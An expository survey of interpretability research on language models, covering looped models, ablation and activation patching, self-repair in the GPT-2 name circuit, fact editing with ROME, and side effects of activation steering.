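Several groups are now building models that feed more information back down than a single chosen token carries. Tirosh and colleagues built a model called LIFT that feeds back the chosen token along with the probabilities of up to 1,024 likely next tokens. The model in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) can feed back its hidden state without choosing a token. Such feedback helps most when a model must track something that changes at every step. Tirosh and colleagues gave two-layer models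 a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the final order. An ordinary transformer could handle sequences of up to 6 rearrangements but did no better than chance by 12. A LIFT model that had learned from a recurrent model got 96% right at 32, although it had trained on sequences of at most 16.

A route that can carry more information is harder to read. A researcher can at least look through a list of likely words, but a hidden state needs as much interpretation as any other activity in the network.

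### Influence during training

During training, later layers influence earlier ones. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and for an early weight this depends on the later weights that process its output. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each outputs w₂w₁x. If the correct output is 6x, one training run might end with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, and another with w₁ = −3 and w₂ = −2. Both networks are correct, but combining the first layer of one with the second layer of the other gives −6x.

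Training has adapted the two layers to each other, but no signal runs backward when the network is used. The first layer of the first network still outputs 3x even if w₂ changes. Training differs in this way from retroactivity, where a downstream part alters an upstream one while the system is running.

Training can also affect where in a network a computation happens. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a shuffled list of links that joined 16 nodes in a ring. Each model had to start at a given node, follow a given number of links and name the node it reached. The researchers knew the right node at every step, so they could look for each one in every layer.

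When the researchers measured the error only at the final layer, ordinary 32-layer models that learned the task showed almost no trace of the intermediate nodes before layer 25. The nodes then appeared in quick succession. When the researchers also measured the error at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes appeared more gradually, beginning at layer 10 or 16. The two sets of models also had different learning rates, so the extra error signals may not account for the whole difference. Still, the models did the same task in different layers, so a researcher can't infer a function's location from the task alone.

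### Models that reuse their layers

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a word. Some looped models have ordinary layers before and after the block, and some feed the original input back in on every loop, a technique called input injection. A block of four layers that runs eight times performs 32 steps with the weights of four layers.

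Each layer in such a block runs at several points in the sequence. Layer 2 runs at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 30. Layer 4 runs after layer 2 in each loop, and before layer 2 runs again in the next. A researcher can still write out all 32 steps in order, and information moves only forward through them. But if she changes the weights at step 6, she also changes them at the seven other steps that use layer 2. She can change the activity at step 6 alone, but that is a different experiment from changing the weights.

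The state after many loops depends on how much of the old state each loop keeps. Suppose a block has two layers. The first multiplies the state by a number ρ, and the second adds 3. The state starts at 0.

| ρ | State after each loop | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63, ... | Settles at 6 |
| 1 | 3, 6, 9, 12, ... | Drifts without limit |
| −0.9 | 3, 0.3, 2.73, 0.54, ... | Swings from side to side, slowly settling at 1.58 |
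| −1 | 3, 0, 3, 0, ... | Swings forever |

A fixed point is a state that another loop would leave unchanged, although the layers still change the activity within each loop. With ρ = 0.5, the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6, so each layer receives the same input on every loop.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in trained models. They ran four models for up to 128 loops on school mathematics problems. They measured how widely each layer spread its attention over the preceding text and compared the pattern across each loop with the pattern across the layers of an ordinary transformer.

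| Model | Loops in training | Settles into a cycle | Correlation with ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | Yes | −0.24 |

Ordinary transformers tend to process text in stages. Attention often spreads most widely in the early layers, the middle layers hold the representations most useful for classifying text, and the last layers refine the choice of the next word. Retrofitted Llama repeats the middle stages on every loop and uses non-looped layers for the first and last stages. Ouro loops all its layers, so every loop goes through all the stages. Its early layers therefore start each later loop by converting a nearly finished prediction back into a form the middle layers can use.

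The resemblance is unsurprising in Retrofitted Llama, because other researchers made it by adding a loop to an ordinary trained model. Ouro and Parcae had loops from the start of training, so they are better evidence that looped models develop these stages on their own. Huginn settles into a stable cycle without these stages, so a stable cycle doesn't guarantee them. Blayney and colleagues attribute their absence to Huginn's design, which rescales the activity at every layer.

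The comparison also averages over all the attention heads in a layer, so two loops could spread attention equally widely while moving quite different information. The repeated pattern is good evidence that each layer plays a similar general role on every loop, but it does not show what a given loop contributes to the answer.

### What each loop contributes

The ring task is better suited to that question because every step has a known result. Sesodia and colleagues trained looped models on it and looked for the intermediate nodes after each loop. In a model with a four-layer block and eight loops, the nodes of an eight-link path appeared roughly one per loop. In a model with an eight-layer block and four loops, several nodes appeared within a single loop.

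In the first model, the same four layers help to find every node, so it makes little sense to ask which layer finds the third one. It is better to describe the block as following a link from whatever node it currently holds. The block can have one rule and still produce a different result each time, like the unit that multiplies its two inputs.

To check that the model used these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues copied its internal state from one problem into another with the same ring but a different starting node. They copied the state at the positions where the model forms its answer, then let the remaining loops run. In two of three models, copying after the second loop was enough to make the model always give the answer to the problem the state came from. In the third, copying had to wait until after the sixth loop.

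A harder test gave weaker results. The researchers copied the state from a problem with a different ring but the same starting node. A model that simply continues from its current node should follow the first ring until the copy and the second ring afterwards, but only one of five models did this. The copied state clearly influences the answer, though most of the models may not follow links as simply as the order of the nodes suggests.

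These networks have at most 26 million parameters and perform one artificial task. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of a similar step-by-step chain in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Lu's group used a less sensitive method and partly because Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops. Either explanation could be right. A simpler possibility is that ordinary text rarely requires a definite sequence of steps.

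### Drift and oscillation

Ouro's attention patterns hardly change from loop to loop at first, but its layers begin to behave differently well beyond the four loops used in training. Its developers had already found that extra loops made its answers worse. The change from one loop to the next becomes small, but small changes in a consistent direction add up, so they don't show that a model has settled.

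Blayney and colleagues tested whether instability causes this change in the layers' behaviour. They built small versions of Parcae where a number ρ sets how much of the state carries over between loops, much as in the two-layer example. The models trained with about eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the activity kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Since the models differed mainly in ρ, this is strong evidence that stable dynamics keep the stages from drifting.

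Most tokens in Huginn settled, but about 0.02% went into orbits or kept drifting, and a long opening instruction about the model's personality raised this to 0.14%. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye. Tokens also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position is a poor predictor of how many loops it needs. A description of the model "after ten loops" may therefore include some tokens whose computation has finished and others that are still changing.

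Oscillation isn't always wasted motion. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. The state of one network, FPRM, swings from side to side as it approaches a solution, as in the example with ρ = −0.9. Near the solution, they describe the swinging part u and the rest of the state e by

u(t+1) = S u(t)

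e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t).

If u decays more slowly than e would on its own, u keeps disturbing e through B, and the whole state settles only as fast as u. Factoring out the swinging part reduced FPRM's settling time from 218 layer evaluations to 162.

But when Park and Rusch halved the swinging from an early point, before the network had reached its final answer, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a similar amount of activity in a direction that didn't swing had no clear effect, and neither did halving the swinging after the answer had stabilised. Ablating the same pattern can therefore give different results depending on the loop at which the ablation begins.

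A network's state can also keep moving after its answer is final. For example, if the state is an arrow that turns by 10 degrees on every loop, and the output depends only on the arrow's length, the arrow never reaches a fixed point, but the answer is final once the length stops changing. Park and Rusch built a network called QRR that stops when the only remaining motion is rotation that cannot affect its output. On Sudoku it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 99.9% of the answers it stopped on were correct. QRR's designers knew which motion was irrelevant because they had built it in, but someone studying an ordinary looped language model would have to find that out by experiment.

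### When stages are enough

A stage-by-stage explanation of a looped model works if each layer does the same job on every loop the model runs. The models that settle come close to meeting this condition, at least in their broad stages, and so does Ouro within its trained range. If the layers' jobs change from loop to loop, a researcher can still explain the steps one at a time, but the explanation grows with the number of loops and may not apply to a longer run.

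Stable dynamics do not make the layers' contributions to the final state separable. In the two-layer example with ρ = 0.5, the state settles at 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, and this 6 cannot be divided into a share for each layer, just as a product cannot be divided into shares for its factors. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes language models that keep looping until the state almost stops changing and then read the answer from that state. To explain such an answer, a researcher needs to know both what makes the state a fixed point and which stages led to it.

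Settling also affects the results of interventions. If a researcher adds 1 to the state on a single loop in the example, the effect halves on each later loop and soon disappears. If she changes the second layer so that it adds 4 instead of 3 on every loop, the state settles at 8 instead of 6, a shift twice as large as the change she made. With ρ = 0.9, the same change would move the settled state by 10. She could therefore conclude from the first experiment that the layer hardly matters and from the second that it matters a great deal.

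## Removing, swapping and editing parts of language models

In a looped model, the effect of a change depends on how many loops it is applied to. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary transformer, which runs each layer once per token. But a researcher who removes a component still has to choose what to replace it with and whether to let the outputs of later components change as a result.

### What takes the component's place

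Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and one attention head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". The head adds 1 to that logit on average over many texts and 0.8 on one text chosen at random, and it subtracts 1 on "The Colosseum is in". If nothing else in the model responds, four common interventions on this head each change the "Paris" logit by a different amount.

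| Method | What replaces the head's output | Change in the logit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | −3 | What does the head's whole output contribute? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many texts | −2 | What does it contribute beyond its usual output? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a random text | −2.2 | What happens if it responds to the wrong text? |
| Activation patching | Its output on a chosen contrasting text | −4 | How much of the difference between these two texts passes through it? |

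Zero ablation also removes any constant signal that later layers rely on, as it did in the InterpBench networks. Mean ablation keeps that signal, but the average may be an activation that no real text produces. Resample ablation uses a real activation, but the result varies with the random text chosen, so researchers repeat it with different texts and average the results. Activation patching lets the researcher choose which difference to test, for instance by changing only the name of the building, but the result applies only to that difference.

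Patching can go in two directions, called noising and denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the original text and copies in a component's activation from the contrasting text. This tests whether the model needs the component when everything else is working. In denoising, she runs the model on the contrasting text and copies in the original activation, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. With redundant components, as in max(a, b), noising one has no effect but denoising one restores the whole output. With a × b, the reverse is true.

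Researchers can also swap just one subspace of a model's activity, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this can have a larger effect than swapping all the activity. Suppose the difference between two texts raises a logit by 3 through one direction and lowers it by 1 through another. Swapping everything changes the logit by 2, which is the actual difference between the two texts' logits, but swapping only the first direction changes it by 3. A subspace trained to have as large an effect as possible will tend to leave out directions with the opposite effect.

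### Total and direct effects

Later components can respond when a component is removed. Suppose head A adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and a later component B reads A's output and subtracts 70% of it, or 1.4. The rest of the model adds 3, so the logit is 3.6. If the researcher removes A but holds B at its original output, the logit falls by 2, which is A's direct effect. If she lets B respond, B subtracts nothing and the logit falls only to 3. This fall of 0.6 is A's total effect. Researchers call the difference between the two effects, 1.4, self-repair.

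Suppose instead that B adds nothing while A is present and adds 1.4 when A is removed. Removing A lowers the logit from 5 to 3 if B is held fixed, or to 4.4 if B is free to respond. The direct and total effects are again 2 and 0.6, but B is now a backup that starts raising the logit, whereas in the earlier case it stopped lowering it. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to look at what B was doing before she removed A.

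### A circuit for choosing a name

Much of the research on self-repair uses one well-understood circuit. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues asked how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang's group explained the behaviour with 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the chosen name.

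This is among the most complete modular explanations of anything a language model does, and later work supports the order of its steps. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated 36 pairs of heads, each containing an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information. In every pair, each head mattered less once the other was ablated, as expected if both belong to the same chain. Researchers have also described circuits for other narrow tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year.

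Three name movers seem to carry out the last step of the name circuit, but ablating all three has surprisingly little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Wang's group found eight other heads that appeared to make up for the loss, and called them backup name movers.

### How models make up for damage

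*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in the recall of facts. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They used resampling to ablate one whole attention layer at a time, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer. MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention, also responded. Some late ones had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in that logit. Wang's group had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches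 off random units, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text and models from several families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head.

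Part of the repair happens even if no other component changes its output. Before calculating logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

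Some single neurons in late layers also counteracted an attention head's effect, and did so less when the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, different neurons responded on different texts, so there may be no fixed set of repair neurons.

Compensation can even happen inside a single attention head. A head divides its attention among tokens in shares that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. If a researcher blocks one token, the other receives all the attention and the head's output stays the same.

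### Brakes and backups

A component that acts as a brake should respond differently to partial damage than one that acts as a backup. A brake that always subtracts a fixed share of a signal will subtract proportionally less as the signal weakens, while a backup may do nothing until the signal is almost gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this in four models that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they take on the opposite statement, and measured what later components contributed at each step.

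Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as brakes. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also acted as brakes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition.

This is good evidence for brakes, but the main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. They also found that rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures come from different interventions, and giving a neuron the opposite value doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, whereas deleting a head usually does.

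Parts of a model also oppose one another when the model is undamaged. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the layer before it had written. The average similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. This makes it more plausible that standing brakes, parts that oppose others even in an undamaged model, contribute to self-repair. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers cannot be the only cause.

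True backups are harder to find. A backup that does nothing while the main heads work looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once with the three name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows when the name movers are gone. A randomly chosen backup from Wang's list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method avoids testing every combination of heads, but someone has to identify the main ones first.

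Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the heads on Wang's list behave differently from one another. Removing the name movers raised one head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, as expected of a backup, but left the effects of three others about the same. The circuit therefore probably contains both brakes and backups, along with some heads that do the same job as the name movers whether or not the name movers are present.

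The mixture of repair sources also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source contributed on the name task. When they ablated the ten most important retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and rescaling contributed the rest.

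They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release, 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smaller one. Ablation may therefore be a better guide to a head's direct effect in larger models, at least for this task. However, McGrath and colleagues' 70% came from a model with 7 billion parameters, so size is not the only factor. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name mover grew with fine-tuning, so training matters too.

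### Checking the name circuit

Noising and denoising rank the heads in the name circuit very differently, so a researcher who patches in only one direction will miss part of the circuit. By denoising, one name mover is the most important head in the model, and restoring it alone raises the right name's lead by 2.6 logits. By noising, it ranks only twelfth, with an effect of 0.3. The nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but eight of them fall out of the top 26 by denoising, because restoring one of them does little without the heads it works with.

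How much the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads disagree depends on the contrasting text. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the sentence, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When they used a sentence with three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51. Only the second contrast reveals the heads that detect repetition, so swapping the names produces closer agreement but misses part of the mechanism.

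The name circuit is not completely faithful, because ablating the 118 heads outside it lowered the right name's lead by about 1.4 logits. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the lead by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The outside heads therefore raise the lead by 1.4 logits when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.1 when the circuit is ablated, so no single number describes their contribution. This resembles the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found in planted circuits.

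These checks show that the effects of the name circuit's parts depend on one another, though they don't overturn the explanation of the circuit. Some of the gaps can be filled. When Gong and colleagues took an incomplete version of the circuit and added the heads their method had found, their measure of incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Planted networks may make such problems look rarer than they are. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench collection, the effect of a component did not depend on the rest of the network at all.

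### What an ablation can support by itself

An ablation can directly support only one of the four claims, independent modulation, and only if the researcher also measures the functions she wants to keep. If the model can no longer do one task but still does several others as well as before, she has removed one function without changing those others. This result holds only for complete removal, with the replacement and texts she used. It does not show that the components are independent, because other components may have changed their output in ways that kept the remaining functions intact.

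An ablation is weaker evidence for locality because the component may have only a permissive role, as Nif does in the finches' song. To support locality, the researcher also has to show that most of the rest of the model is unnecessary. The name circuit shows how much the result of that test depends on what she leaves in place.

A single ablation cannot establish that a model is decomposable, because that requires predicting how its parts behave together. Information flows in one direction within a forward pass because of the transformer's design, regardless of the ablation's result.

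### Finding a fact and editing it

Ablation and patching change a single run, whereas editing changes the weights, so the model gives a new answer every time. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of denoising called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, and then edited the weights there. Tracing has three steps:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
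2. The researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.1%.
3. She runs the noised text again, copies the original activity of a few neighbouring layers back in at one token, and measures how much of the probability returns.

On average, early and middle MLP layers restored the most. Meng's group built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer in that range. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME at layer 6 raised the probability of a chosen false answer by 99% of the possible amount.

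In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also predicts which layer is best to edit for a particular fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried edits at nine layers. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well when tracing found more of the fact there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

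These figures may understate how useful tracing is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. A wider comparison of four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, gives more convincing evidence. In that comparison, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

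Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They suggest that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, while an edit can succeed wherever it can override that fact. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit that makes a sixth layer add 10 to the logit for "Portland" will change the answer, although that layer never stored the fact. If edits work this way, the original five layers may still raise the logit for "Seattle" afterwards. A successful edit is then weak evidence about where the fact was stored, and it doesn't show that the fact is gone.

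The relationship between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was 0.33, and edits worked over a much wider range of layers than expected from tracing. Both correlations are across layers, not individual facts, so the LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues.

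A good edit should also change the model's answers to rewordings of the same prompt without changing its answers about similar subjects. If an edit makes the model place Paris in Italy, for instance, the model should still place Marseille in France. Hase and colleagues scored edits on both criteria, and tracing was no more useful for predicting these scores.

Neither score tests whether the model also changes its answers about what follows from the new fact. In one example, an edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. A model that had fully incorporated this change would also give a different answer about which currency the students use. But an edit can score well by changing the answer to one question, however it is worded, and preserving answers about similar subjects, even if the model's other answers still imply that the university is in Spain.

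## Side effects of steering and narrow fine-tuning

Editing a fact can change too little about a model, but attempts to change its general behaviour often affect other behaviours as well. Researchers can measure these side effects with steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity. Steering tests independent modulation more directly than ablation does, because a researcher can turn one behaviour up or down in small steps and watch all the others. This is close to Sternberg's requirement that an effect hold at every level.

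### Adding a direction

Steering replaces the residual stream h at one layer with

h′ = h + αnv.

Here v is a direction of length 1, n is the usual length of the stream at that layer, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.05, the added vector's length is 5% of n. A negative α reduces the behaviour.

To find a direction for caution, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call for a cautious or a careless answer. She records the stream at the end of each prompt, subtracts the careless prompt's stream from the cautious prompt's, and averages the differences across pairs. She then scales this average to length 1 to get v.

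Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used this method to find out how steering one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, use of analogies and strictness in refusing requests, and built a steering direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They tested three open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a direction only if it reliably changed its own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions respectively, but looked for side effects on all 67 behaviours.

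The researchers steered each model at five strengths on 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to complaints by angry customers and borderline harmful requests. The model wrote four answers to each prompt at each strength, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. They then averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied by the range of strengths to get the total change in one behaviour from steering another. They call the table of these changes a cross-effect matrix.

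Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9.

Several controls suggest that these effects are real. In a small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. When the researchers built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, the two rankings of effects had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variation. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers were no more common among the significant effects than among all the pairs tested.

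A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, steering that makes a model elaborate more also tends to raise initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower brevity. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance, so overlap between the judge's definitions cannot account for the 64%. About half of the significant effects stay largely the same when the researchers subtract the elaboration pattern. Holding elaboration constant would therefore shrink many side effects, but hundreds would remain.

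### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Steering behaviour A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Researchers often try to anticipate side effects from the cosine similarity of the two behaviours' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This number is the same whichever behaviour they steer, so they can't use it to predict these differences.

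Effects can be asymmetric even in a linear system, because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction in which later layers read it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers. A researcher steers towards behaviour A by adding (1, 0) and towards behaviour B by adding (0.6, 0.8). Later layers express A in proportion to the first number minus the second, and B in proportion to the second number plus half the first.

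| Added to the stream | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for A, (1, 0) | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Direction for B, (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | +1.1 |

The cosine similarity is 0.6, yet steering A raises B and steering B lowers A. Making the two steering directions perpendicular doesn't remove these side effects. Subtracting from A's direction the part that lies along B's gives (0.64, −0.48), and steering along it still changes B by −0.16. Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in language models in which perpendicular steering directions still interfered with one another.

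Across the three models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. People often check the safety of a new direction by comparing it with the direction for refusing harmful requests, assuming that low similarity means little risk. The researchers found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

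### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict side effects by estimating how a change travels through the model. Their method never steers the model:

1. The model writes between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, and the researchers record its activity at the layer where they would steer and at a layer four or five further on.
2. For each behaviour j, they fit a probe r_j, a simple linear formula that predicts the judge's score from activity at the later layer.
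3. They fit a matrix W that predicts activity at the later layer from activity at the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction v_i, they calculate Wv_i, the expected change at the later layer, and use the probe to read off its effect on behaviour j.

The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is the inner product ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩. It can differ from the forecast for steering j and measuring i, because each behaviour has one direction for steering and another for reading.

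The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to choose its settings. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. According to an appendix, however, plain cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases it flagged, and the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance.

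Asymmetry therefore can't be the main reason cosine similarity does badly. A symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in every pair with opposite signs, but if those make up 18% to 26% of the pairs, it could still be right about 87% to 91% of the effects. The new method's clearer advantages are that it works for behaviours with no reliable steering direction and that it is better at ranking all the side effects of a new direction. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeated measurements would have a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91 with each other, so most of the structure in the side effects remains unexplained.

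W could also mispredict the effects of steering because the researchers fit it to ordinary activity, and later components may resist an artificial change, as they do in self-repair. But when the researchers steered the models and gave the probes the real change at the later layer instead of W's prediction, the rankings improved noticeably in only one model, so the probes seem to be the weaker part of the method.

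The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour it affected. Some behaviours change no matter what the researcher steers, and a list of these identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. But making that list requires measurements from many steering experiments.

### True coupling and faulty interventions

Researchers can measure a side effect even when the two behaviours do not depend on each other inside the model. They may have intervened too strongly, used a direction that mixes several concepts, or relied on a judge that scores inaccurately.

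Excessive strength is the easiest of these to demonstrate. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as personality traits, pirate talk and imitations of Marie Curie. As they increased the strength, the intended trait grew, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 88 when they asked the model to behave that way. That average includes strengths well past the peak, so it overstates how much careful steering reduces coherence.

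Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared careful and careless settings directly. They steered three models to refuse fewer harmful requests, to make fewer things up or to show less bias, using five steering methods. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas, and summarised the unintended changes as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²).

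Squaring stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another, but it also makes random variation add to the total. In their standard setting, the researchers rejected any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts. Without this filter, steering against refusal and against made-up answers worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled.

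Steering strength cannot explain all the side effects, because some remained with the filter on. Ong and colleagues likewise used only strengths at which the text showed no sign of breaking down. Within that range, scores changed mostly linearly with strength, with some curvature. A straight line through zero means even weak steering has side effects in proportion to its intended effect.

A poor direction is harder to rule out. If the prompts that call for caution also call for longer answers, the difference between the averages will reflect both length and caution. Steering with it will make answers longer, even if the model could be more cautious without writing more. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of two-choice questions to test what makes a direction reliable. Steering worked more consistently when the differences between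 paired examples pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the resulting direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found that the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict success (correlation −0.045). The two results need not conflict, because Braun's measure also accounts for the spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are 2 units apart overlap heavily if each is spread over 10 units, while groups 1 unit apart do not overlap if each is spread over half a unit. The tasks also differed, since Braun scored choices between two answers and Bas and Novak scored free text.

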